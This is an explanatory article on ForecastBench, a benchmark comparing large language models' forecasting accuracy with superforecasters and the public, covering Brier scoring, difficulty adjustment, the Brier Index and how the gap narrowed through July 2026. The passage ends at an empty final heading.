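# ForecastBench: the accuracy gap between LLMs, superforecasters and the public

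## How does ForecastBench work, and what gap did it find in 2024?

ForecastBench is a public benchmark of how accurately large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) predict real events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced it in September 2024 and still runs it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, co-author of *Superforecasting*, helped design it. Every two weeks, FRI gives the models several hundred yes/no questions, collects a probability for each, and scores the probabilities as the answers become known. In July 2024, it also gave a sample of the questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

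Researchers had tested LLMs on forecasting before, mostly with fixed lists of past questions. A question such as "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023?" is a fair test only if the model's training data ends before 2023 does. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) argue in *ForecastBench* that such lists quickly become outdated. Some of the same researchers had earlier built one from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and the newest models' training data soon extended past January 2024. Developers' stated cut-off dates are also only estimates, and later rounds of training can add newer facts. ForecastBench therefore uses only questions whose answers are unknown on the day forecasts are due, so the answers can't be in any model's training data.

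### The Brier score

The benchmark measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(f − o)²

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The score for a set of questions is the average of the scores on each question, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

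The rule rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance of an event is *p*, the expected score for a forecast *f* is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating. The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can avoid. Because this term varies between questions, a score of 0.10 may be excellent on one set and poor on another, which is why FRI later added a correction for difficulty. FRI did not need this correction in July 2024 because it compared people and models on the same 200 questions.

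### One round from start to finish

Each night an automated process refreshes a bank of questions from nine sources. Four are sites where people publish forecasts: Manifold, Polymarket, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These supply the *market questions*, and the process prioritizes those with a lot of human activity, which tend to be better posed. The other five are regularly updated datasets: ACLED (counts of battles, riots and protests), DBnomics (official statistics, including weather records), FRED (economic series), Wikipedia and Yahoo! Finance. The process generates *dataset questions* from these by filling in templates. Half of the 6,435 questions in the bank that Karger and colleagues describe came from ACLED, so the sampling is designed to draw equal numbers from each source and then to cover a spread of topics.

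One market question in the July 2024 round, taken from Metaculus, was whether the Cavendish banana would account for less than 50% of worldwide banana exports before 2035. A dataset question in the same round was whether the daily average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a later date than on 21 July 2024, the day forecasts were due. Forecasters made one forecast of the final outcome for the banana question, but eight for the Abbeville question, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and one, three, five and ten years ahead. The first of those dates was 28 July 2024, and the last is in July 2034.

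FRI draws the questions ten days before the due date to leave time for surveying people. It records a *freeze value* for each question, which is that day's market price or crowd forecast for a market question, or the latest figure in the underlying series for a dataset question. The freeze value was 48% for the bananas question and 17.95°C for the Abbeville question.

LLM teams receive the questions only on the day forecasts are due. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) explains that FRI publishes the set at 00:00 UTC and closes submissions at 23:59 the same day. The short window makes it impractical for a team to have people answer by hand, and it gives humans and models access to the same news. In 2024, a set had 1,000 questions, half of them pairs of other questions, and required about 11,250 separate probabilities. The sets have since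 shrunk. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes 250 market and 250 dataset questions and mentions no pairs.

When a model skipped a question in 2024, FRI filled in a forecast and scored that. It used 50% for dataset questions and the crowd forecast on the due date for market questions. Karger and colleagues defend the generous market substitute by arguing that teams should gain nothing from scraping the market sites themselves. The strongest models answered every question, so the rule had little effect on the top rankings.

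Scoring then runs every night. Dataset questions resolve as each date passes and the source publishes its figure, and the resolutions can change if the source revises its data.

### Scoring a question that has no answer yet

Market questions are hard to score because many stay open for years. The banana question, for example, can resolve early only if the Cavendish collapses. In 2024, FRI scored open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast, reasoning that crowd forecasts become more accurate as a question nears resolution.

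Suppose the crowd stays at 48%. A forecaster who said 50% scores 0.0004, almost perfect, and one who said 10% scores 0.144. If the Cavendish then survives to 2035, the same two forecasts score 0.25 and 0.01. Until the question resolves, then, the rule favours anyone who stays near the crowd, including a model that repeats a price from its prompt, and penalises anyone who departs from the crowd for good reasons. It also makes everyone's score look slightly better, because the comparison with a price leaves out the p(1 − p) term. The effect was large in 2024. A revised preprint of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) includes a dummy forecaster that always answers 50%. It scored 0.250 on dataset questions, as it must, and 0.184 on market questions, which is possible only if many of the market scores were still comparisons with a crowd forecast.

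FRI seems to have stopped counting open questions, although the slides that Karger and colleagues showed at the ICLR machine-learning conference in April 2025 still describe the practice. In August 2026, a pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the superforecasters' market score from the 57 questions in their round that had resolved by then. The result was 75.58, and the published score is 75.6 on the scale FRI now uses. A match that close would be unlikely if open questions still counted. Dominus also reports that FRI now fills all missing forecasts with 50%.

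### The two human panels

FRI recruited 500 members of the public through the survey company Prolific and Facebook advertisements, after a short screening survey that removed people who, for example, answered suspiciously fast. Each participant earned $10 and spent about an hour on 20 questions drawn at random from the human set of 200. Each question received at least 40 responses, with an average of 49.

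The 39 superforecasters worked under quite different conditions. They had nine days and were each guaranteed $1,000, with bonuses for accuracy. Each began alone with 20 random questions. Roughly halfway through, FRI opened a group stage in which they could read and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons, revise their own, and take on more questions. Many took on more, and the average reached 8 forecasts per question, about double what the assigned 20 would have produced, though some questions had only 3.

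FRI scored the median forecast of each panel on each question, so the human entries on the leaderboard represent small groups, and the superforecasters had talked to each other. Dominus found that the file of human questions also contained the market prices, and found superforecasters citing those prices in their written reasons.

FRI also tested 17 LLMs, none specially trained for the task, with several prompts. The most successful was usually a "scratchpad" prompt, which has the model give reasons for no and for yes, make a first estimate, and check it for over- or underconfidence. Some runs also included the crowd forecast on market questions, retrieved news articles, or both.

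### The gap

These are the main results from the ICLR 2025 version of the paper. They cover the 200 questions given to human forecasters, with dataset questions scored at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days.

| Forecaster | Dataset (422 forecasts) | Market (76 forecasts) | Overall | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.076–0.116 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.101–0.141 |
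| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with crowd forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.099–0.146 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without crowd forecast | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.113–0.158 |

The overall score is the mean of the two columns: (0.118 + 0.074) / 2 = 0.096. Since the 76 market forecasts carry the same total weight as the 422 dataset forecasts, each market forecast counts more than five times as much as each dataset forecast. This weighting affects the apparent tie between the public and the best LLM, Claude. Claude was clearly more accurate than the public on dataset questions and clearly less accurate on market questions, and the two differences cancel when weighted equally.

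Claude's two rows have the same dataset score because only the market prompts differed. On market questions, Claude's score was 0.026 worse without the crowd forecast. Even with the crowd forecast, Claude did worse on these questions than the public median.

The superforecasters' lead over each of the other rows has a p-value below 0.001, even where the intervals overlap. The intervals show how far each score might move with a different set of questions, and a harder set would worsen everyone's score. The test compares two forecasters on each question, which removes most of that shared effect. Claude still beat the superforecaster median on 31% of questions, and the public did so on 22%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the test treats questions as independent and may overstate the certainty if forecasts on related questions tend to be wrong together. I think this concern applies to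 the 422 dataset forecasts, which come from only about 105 questions, each asked for four dates.

The full table includes an artificial entrant that submitted nothing and so received the substitute for every missing forecast. On market questions that substitute was the crowd forecast on the due date, and it scored 0.073, level with the superforecasters' 0.074. The rule behind these scores favours the crowd, so the tie may understate what the superforecasters added to the market. On the 57 questions that had resolved by August 2026, Dominus puts the superforecasters at 0.083 and the due-date crowd at 0.100. The two sets of questions differ, and 57 is a small number (the 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.002 to 0.035). Still, the lead appeared once real outcomes replaced crowd forecasts, as one would expect if the old rule had been hiding some skill.

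### Why the figures changed between versions

FRI's announcement in September 2024 gave different numbers, and people still quote them. All three versions of the paper use the same forecasts.

| Version | Dataset horizons | Forecasts scored | Superforecasters | Public | Best LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 7 and 30 days | 287 | 0.093 | 0.107 | 0.111 |
| Revised preprint | 7, 30 and 90 days | 393 | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
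| ICLR 2025 | 7, 30, 90 and 180 days | 498 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 0.122 |

Part of the change comes from the extra horizons, which surprisingly made the dataset questions easier for people. The superforecasters' dataset score fell from about 0.135 (inferred from the first version's overall and market scores) to 0.126 and then 0.118. This may be because some questions are easier to answer over longer horizons. In the Abbeville question, for example, it is hard to predict whether 28 July will be warmer than 21 July, but almost anyone can say whether 17 January will be.

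Market scores moved the other way as questions resolved and crowd forecasts shifted. The superforecasters went from 0.051 to 0.059 to 0.074, and the public from 0.048 to 0.072 to 0.089, so the public was slightly ahead on market questions in the first version. The overall gap between the two groups later widened from 0.014 to 0.025, mostly because of these market scores. The ICLR figures are better to quote because they rest on more outcomes, but they too could still change, since some market questions were open when they were calculated.

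### Combination questions and news

The pairs that made up half of the 2024 LLM set are called *combination questions*. For each pair of ordinary questions, the forecaster estimates the probability of every possible result: both events happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. To do this well, the forecaster has to account for any link between the events. For example, a US recession and a record high for the S&P 500 share index are hardly independent, though the index and Spain's chances at the World Cup probably are.

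When Karger and colleagues added these combination questions to the 200 ordinary ones, the gap between superforecasters and the best LLM roughly doubled. Superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096, and the best LLM, now GPT-4o with the crowd forecast, 0.130. However, people hadn't answered the combination questions themselves. FRI multiplied the probabilities they gave for the two parts, as if the events were independent.

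Karger and colleagues point out that this handicaps the humans, who might have accounted for the links between questions. But multiplication also helps them, because it guarantees that the four probabilities add up to 100%, which a model had to ensure by itself. At most one of the four results can come true, so sensible forecasts should score lower here than on single questions, and the human scores did fall. On the dataset questions, scores rose instead for models such as Claude (from 0.138 to 0.154) and GPT-4o (from 0.161 to 0.175). The extra gap may be due as much to poor handling of joint probabilities as to poor foresight, so the single questions give a cleaner comparison.

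Retrieved news did not help the models either. When the prompt included the crowd forecast, adding articles worsened Claude's score from 0.122 to 0.127 on the human questions and from 0.123 to 0.143 on the full set of 1,000. GPT-4o improved slightly on the human questions, from 0.137 to 0.133, but got worse on the full set. The 2024 result is mainly evidence about the retrieval pipeline, and doesn't show that current information is useless for forecasting. GPT-4 wrote search queries of a few words, and GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, summarised the articles.

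## How are forecasters compared when they answered different questions?

People and models answered the same questions in July 2024. The models have answered new questions since, but by July 2026 FRI had not asked the superforecasters to forecast again. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, has no questions in common with the superforecasters, as Bastani and colleagues point out, and neither does any later model.

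Raw Brier scores can mislead when forecasters answered different questions. If half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who knows only that rate answers 50% every time and scores 0.25. If 5% happen, a forecaster who knows only that rate answers 5% every time and gets a better score, 0.0475, without any more skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) therefore warns against comparing Brier scores across sets with different base rates. In a test of seven models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model, though the second figure is imprecise with so few models. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variation on ForecastBench questions to question difficulty.

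In October 2025, FRI introduced the *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score on it. FRI estimates difficulty differently for dataset questions and market questions. Murphy gives the formulas, citing FRI's methodology report.

### Dataset questions

For dataset questions, FRI fits what statisticians call a two-way fixed-effects model to all the scores at once:

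score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

or, for forecaster *i* on question *j*,

bᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here b is the ordinary Brier score, α measures how inaccurate the forecaster is, γ measures how hard the question is, and ε is what the other two terms don't explain. The adjusted score on a question is b − γ, plus the average γ of all questions. Adding the average returns the result to the Brier scale.

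The method requires some overlap in the questions that forecasters answered. In this invented example, the superforecasters answered only the 2024 questions, a new model answered only the 2026 questions, and an intermediate model answered both.

| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2026 questions | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.12 | – | 0.14 |
| Intermediate model | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
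| New model | – | 0.17 | 0.15 |

On raw scores, the new model trails the superforecasters by 0.05. But the intermediate model scored 0.04 worse on the 2026 questions than on the 2024 ones, which suggests the 2026 questions were harder by that amount. Setting the average difficulty to zero gives question effects of −0.02 for 2024 and +0.02 for 2026. Subtracting these from the raw scores gives 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 for the superforecasters and 0.17 − 0.02 = 0.15 for the new model, so the adjusted gap is 0.01.

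This depends on the intermediate model being equally skilled on both occasions. Suppose 0.01 of its decline came from its training data getting old. Then the 2026 questions would be only 0.03 harder, and the superforecasters' true lead would be 0.02. Ageing intermediate models therefore make newer models look better than they are. FRI limits the problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cut-off, a rule that Dominus describes. But no single model can then connect July 2024 with mid-2026, so the comparison has to pass through at least two generations of models, and errors can build up at each step.

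The equation also gives each question a single difficulty figure that applies to all forecasters. Since only models answered the later questions, their scores alone determine how hard those questions appear. If a batch contains questions that confuse LLMs but that an experienced person would find easy, a new model gets credit for handling hard questions, and no one could detect the mistake from the data. FRI warned in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

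### Market questions

On the tournament leaderboard, which includes the human groups and allows AI systems to use tools and market prices, a market question's difficulty is simply the market's own squared error. If *m* is the market price on the day forecasts are due, the adjusted score, before FRI adds the average back, is

(f − o)² − (m − o)²

Suppose the market price on the due date is 60% and a forecaster answers 70%. If the event happens, the forecaster scores 0.09 and the market scores 0.16, for an adjusted score of −0.07. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster scores 0.49 and the market scores 0.36, for an adjusted score of +0.13. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market, and anyone who submits the due-date price gets zero.

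When the true probability is *p*, the expected value of this difference is (f − p)² − (m − p)². The p(1 − p) term, which makes raw scores depend so heavily on the questions, cancels out. In the example, if the true probability is 70%, the forecaster's expected adjusted score is −0.01.

Here the market replaces the intermediate model, so no chain of models is needed. FRI compares the superforecasters with market prices from July 2024 and a current system with prices from its own rounds. This is fair as long as the prices are about equally accurate in both periods. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, today's systems are held to a higher standard than the superforecasters were.

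The due-date price that forecasters are compared against also reflects somewhat better information than the older freeze value in their question sets. Over 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0767 for the due-date price and 0.0843 for the freeze value.

Dominus also used 423,396 resolved forecasts to test whether the market's error is a good measure of a question's difficulty for other forecasters. Where the market's squared error was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. FRI subtracts the full 0.10, so a forecaster who happens to get many questions with high market error will look better than they should. This could have distorted the comparison with people, whose 57 resolved market questions all come from one round, while some AI systems have answered thousands. But the effect is weaker among strong forecasters, and Dominus estimates that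 the mix of human questions made the superforecasters look worse by only 0.0006, compared with their 0.0173 lead over the market.

The baseline leaderboard, which ranks LLMs as released, uses the two-way model even for market questions. FRI considers the market an unsuitable reference for these LLMs because they get neither market prices nor tools. FRI told Dominus that it plans to retire this leaderboard.

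### The simulation test and the 50-day wait

Nobody knows the true skill of real forecasters, so FRI tested the adjustment on simulated ones. It could then check how closely each scoring method recovered the order it had built in, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. These are the results as Dominus reports them:

| Scoring method | Correlation with true ranking |
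| --- | --- |
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer Score (compares each forecast with other people's on the same question) | 0.81 |
| Brier Skill Score, absolute version (compares it with a reference forecast) | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

Some of the simulations deliberately selected questions on which market difficulty and forecaster difficulty differed, so the test covered the weakness that Dominus later measured. The test is good evidence that adjusting is better than not adjusting, but much weaker evidence for comparing forecasters with similar accuracy. The superforecasters and the best AI systems are now next to each other in the ranking, and a correlation of 0.91 over the whole field still allows neighbours to swap places.

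New models must wait 50 days before they appear on the tournament leaderboard. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. FRI chose this delay after examining how quickly rankings settle. By 50 days, the correlation for market rankings had levelled off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the models in the top quarter stayed there, so some apparent leaders still drop back after the wait. At 50 days, a new model's dataset score is based only on its 7-day and 30-day forecasts, because its 90-day forecasts have yet to resolve.

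FRI publishes a preliminary leaderboard for those who want results sooner. Entries appear there once 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and market questions don't count.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026, FRI changed how it displays scores. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argue that few people can tell what a score of 0.086 means, because its units are squared probabilities. They propose the *Brier Index*:

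Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight scores 100%, always answering 50% scores 50%, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0%. The superforecasters' overall adjusted score at the time, 0.086, became 70.6%, and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9%. A forecaster could earn 70.6% by assigning a probability of 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't.

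The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. A forecaster who gave a 51% chance to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time, but would have an index of only 51%.

The square root also enlarges differences near the top of the scale. Lowering a Brier score from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 1.6 index points, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. A straight-line trend in Brier scores therefore becomes a curve when converted to index points. When FRI switched scales, its straight-line projection of when AI systems would catch up with the superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, although it had no new forecasts.

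FRI's post originally described the index as *strictly proper*, meaning that, like the Brier score, it rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. FRI reasoned that a transformation must preserve this property if it keeps scores in the same order. A reader objected that this doesn't follow, and FRI published a correction on 5 March.

A single question shows the problem. The square root of (f − o)² is just the distance between the forecast and the outcome, |f − o|, so the index rewards whoever has the smallest expected distance. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7:

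| Forecast | Expected distance | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

On average, the honest forecaster gets a better Brier score, but claiming certainty would get a better index score. This incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows, because FRI averages the scores before taking the square root, and luck affects the average less when there are more questions. Kučinskas and colleagues calculated that with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best forecast for the index is already very close to 70%. ForecastBench scores models on hundreds of questions. Many of them are related, so they are equivalent to a smaller number of independent questions, but the overlap would have to be extreme for that number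 to fall below ten.

The error didn't affect the rankings either, because FRI averages the Brier scores and then transforms the average, a step that keeps the averages in the same order. If FRI had transformed each question's score separately, the order could have changed. For example, if seven of ten questions came true, always answering 100% would have beaten always answering 70%, by the same figures as in the table.

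The overall score needs a separate check because it combines dataset and market results, and averaging the two indices could reverse the ranking given by average Brier scores. For example, one forecaster might have a Brier score of 0.16 on dataset questions and 0.04 on market questions, while another scores 0.0961 on both. The second forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.0961 against 0.10. But the first has the higher average index, because indices of 60 and 80 average 70, while the second forecaster's average is 69.

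The leaderboard of 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, shows that FRI avoids this. It lists the superforecasters at 63.9 for dataset questions, 80.3 for market questions and 70.9 overall. Averaging the two indices would give 72.1. The indices correspond to Brier scores of about 0.130 and 0.039, which average 0.085, and converting that average to an index gives 70.9. FRI therefore averages the Brier scores before transforming them, so the transformation doesn't change the ranking. Murphy's own results average the two indices, so they are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's overall column.

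### Why published scores drift

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. They had made no new forecasts, and their adjusted score, before FRI adds back the average difficulty, was −0.0173 throughout. Dominus traced the fall to that average, which is the market's mean squared error over all resolved questions:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
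| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty added back | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The April average is inferred from the published index. The August average is also available from FRI's daily files of question difficulties, and the two sources agree almost exactly. As more questions resolved, the market's average error turned out to be larger, which raised the constant by 37% and lowered everyone's index. A drop in the index between two dates therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster got worse, and a system's August index can't be compared with the superforecasters' April index.

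Ratios between scores are unreliable even on a single date. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, converted the April figures for market questions back to Brier scores in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It got 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. The arithmetic is correct, but both scores include the constant of 0.0561, so their ratio depends on it. With August's constant, the same performances would score 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error would be 33% larger. The gap in index points would also shrink, from 4.5 to 3.8. Without a constant, the scores would be −0.0173 and about +0.0025, which have no meaningful ratio.

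The difference between the two scores stays at about 0.020 in every version, but the percentage difference changes. The superforecasters' actual error was also not 0.039, since their raw market score was 0.083. FRI's October 2025 statement that GPT-4.5's overall score was 25% higher than the superforecasters' has the same weakness as other percentage comparisons, so the gap of 0.020, between 0.101 and 0.081, is the figure to quote.

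## How has the gap changed since 2024?

The superforecasters' lead over the best AI system shrank from 0.020 in October 2025 to 0.017 in January 2026. In July 2026 they still ranked first overall, but chance could easily explain their margin, and an AI system had overtaken them on market questions.

| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI | Gap | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 round | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 | Brier score, same questions |
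| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score |
| January 2026 | 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.017 | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score |
| March 2026 | 70.6% | 67.9% | 2.7 points | Brier Index |
| 6 July 2026 | 69.3% | 67.7–69.3% | at most 1.6 points | Brier Index |
| April 2026 | 80.3% | 75.8% | 4.5 points | Brier Index, market questions only |
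| August 2026 | 75.6% | 76.6% | −1.0 points | Brier Index, market questions only |

The superforecasters' January score of 0.085 is the best AI's 0.102 minus the reported lead of 0.017. For 6 July, the only known AI score is the fourth-place system's 67.7%, so the best AI scored between that and the superforecasters' score.

Scores in different metrics can't be compared, and scores in the same metric drift over time, so it is safer to compare gaps, preferably in Brier scores. On 6 July, the superforecasters led fourth place by about 0.010 in Brier score, so several AI systems were closer to them than the best AI system had been in March.

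### October 2025: LLMs pass the public

GPT-4.5 was the best LLM when FRI relaunched the leaderboard in October 2025, with an adjusted score of 0.101. GPT-4, released almost two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. That improvement of 0.030 was larger than the remaining gap to the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best LLMs were improving by about 0.016 a year.

The public median had fallen from second place to 22nd. Its forecasts also date from July 2024, so it fell because newer models passed it. The rank doesn't show how far ahead those models were, and one model can take several places if FRI runs it with different prompts. Still, many entries were now ahead of the public, whereas the best LLM of 2024 had only tied with it.

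GPT-4.5's lead was surprising because several newer models had already joined the leaderboard. It did best on market questions, where its forecasts stayed very close to the market prices in its prompt. Another OpenAI model, o3, led on dataset questions, which have no market price to follow.

Access to market prices also affected the measured rate of progress. LLMs given market prices improved by 0.015 a year on market questions, while LLMs without them improved by 0.036. The first group could get close to the market's accuracy by repeating its prices, so better models had less room to improve on earlier ones.

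### January to March 2026: outside teams take the lead among AI systems

FRI opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams in October 2025. By January 2026, entries from Cassi AI and xAI, which develops the Grok models, shared second place behind the superforecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes how the two systems worked.

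xAI's method was simple. It gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and the model's standard tools: web search, search of posts on X, and a Python interpreter for calculations. The model made eight separate forecasts, and xAI submitted their average.

Averaging forecasts helps because the Brier score penalizes large errors disproportionately. If two runs give an event probabilities of 60% and 80% and it happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The average forecast of 70% scores a better 0.09. For any set of runs, the average forecast scores at least as well as the runs do on average.

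Cassi built a longer pipeline:

1. An LLM breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. The system retrieves current articles and discards those that are irrelevant or old.
3. Several models, in this version o3 and GPT-5, make forecasts.
4. Another LLM examines their reasoning and produces a final forecast.
5. On market questions, the system compares this forecast with the market price. If the two differ widely, an LLM reviews the forecast and may change it.

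The last step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01. If this refers to the overall score, the improvement on market questions alone was nearly 0.02, because the step doesn't affect the dataset questions, which make up the other half of the score. Without this step, Cassi would have been well behind xAI in January, so the market price contributed a good deal to its position.

By early March, the gap was still 0.017, and xAI's and Cassi's systems were still level.

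### Spring 2026: AI catches up on dataset questions

In March, four Google DeepMind entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters. Good Judgment called the early result "noise in a small sample".

That is a reasonable reading of those three entries. When a large number of entries are ranked on a few hundred questions, many of them related, the top entries are there partly by luck, and their scores tend to get worse as more results come in.

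The later results are harder to attribute to luck. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By mid-July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Until shortly before then, only Google DeepMind's "green-tree" had done so. The top three entries all came from Torchcast, whose system uses several AI agents to analyse each question and combines commercial models with ones Torchcast trained itself.

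Some of the 17 may have fallen back since, and entries from the same team are likely to succeed or fail together. But FRI's analysis of how rankings stabilize suggests that most early results hold up. It expected many of these systems to stay ahead on dataset questions once they reached the tournament leaderboard.

### July 2026: FRI announces probable parity

On 16 July, FRI announced that several AI systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters. It tested whether each system's overall accuracy could be statistically distinguished from the superforecaster median:

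| System | One-sided p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

Cassi's p-value means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would still come out ahead by at least the observed margin about 41% of the time, so the margin is little evidence of a difference in accuracy.

The superforecasters could have a real lead that is too small to detect with the available questions, so this result isn't evidence of equality either. Nor does it mean that there is a 41% chance that the two are equal. Showing that two forecasters are practically equal requires choosing a difference small enough to ignore and then showing that the data rule out anything larger, which FRI's test does not do.

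On the usual bell-curve approximation, a p-value of 0.41 means the superforecasters led Cassi by about 0.2 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result). They led the xAI and Google DeepMind entries by about one standard error. A lead would have to reach about 1.6 standard errors to count as significant at the usual 5% level. "Parity" therefore includes systems that are noticeably behind in the observed scores, and it is easier to reach with fewer questions because the standard error is larger. FRI's evidence for parity is a good deal stronger for Cassi than for the others.

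#### Who ranked first?

Cassi's entry, which FRI called "the top current system", was the top AI system, but the superforecasters were still first overall. *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), a blog post by Lightning Rod, a company with its own entry on the leaderboard, lists the superforecasters first on 6 July with 69.3% and Lightning Rod's system fourth with 67.7%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reproduces FRI's post on X from 16 July, which has the superforecaster median in the top row of its table. Cassi's p-value is also consistent with this ranking, because a value below 0.5 in a one-sided test of whether the superforecasters are better normally means that they had the better observed score.

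Cassi was ahead of the superforecasters on market questions. FRI described this as a first for any AI system, though it noted that an anonymous entry had also ranked above them. Dominus dates the change to 29 June, 50 days after the date in the name of Cassi's entry, "Cassi-2026-05-10". New entries become visible after 50 days, so Cassi probably took the lead because a new version appeared that day. According to FRI, the design was much the same as in January, with improvements to how the system gathers and organises information and uses data sources.

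The market scores are easier to interpret when compared with the market price on the due date. In April, the best AI system's Brier score was about 0.0025 worse than the market's. By August, Cassi's was 0.022 better than the market's on the questions it had answered, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better on theirs. The change since April is large, but Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is only 0.005, and the uncertainty ranges that Dominus gives imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference. Cassi's first place on market questions is therefore about as uncertain as the superforecasters' first place overall.

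### An earlier claim of parity

Before FRI reported a tie, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had said in *AIA Forecaster* that a system from the investment firm Bridgewater equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. In this system, several AI agents research each question independently and make forecasts. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle these. A statistical correction then pushes the forecast away from 50%, because Alur and colleagues found that LLMs hedge too much, for example by forecasting 60% when the true probability is 85%. Cassi found no need for a similar correction in its own system.

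The AI system scored 0.108 and the superforecaster median 0.111, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses from the forecasting site Metaculus. But the system was tested on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, using a search engine that was supposed to hide everything published after the forecast date. The superforecasters made their forecasts before the outcomes were known.

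Such filters let some newer information leak through. For instance, an article with an old date may have been updated since. Alur and colleagues call this problem *foreknowledge bias*, and the tool they built to detect it found leaks in 1.65% of search results.

The effect of such a small leak rate depends on how many results the system reads for each question. If it reads ten and leaks are spread evenly, about 15% of questions have at least one leaked result. Suppose the system's true score were 0.131, which is 0.020 behind the superforecasters, as GPT-4.5 was in October 2025. Leaks would have to reveal the answer to about 18% of questions to bring its score down to 0.108. Most leaks probably reveal much less than the full answer, and they are likely to cluster on the same questions, so I doubt they could account for a gap that large. They could easily account for the 0.003 lead, since revealing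 about 3% of the answers would be enough.

Alur and colleagues also tested the system on 64 markets that were still open in August 2025, so the answers could not have leaked. They compared it with market prices, not superforecasters, and 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate. The July 2026 result is better evidence because ForecastBench accepts forecasts only before the outcomes are known.

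### How accurate were the projections?

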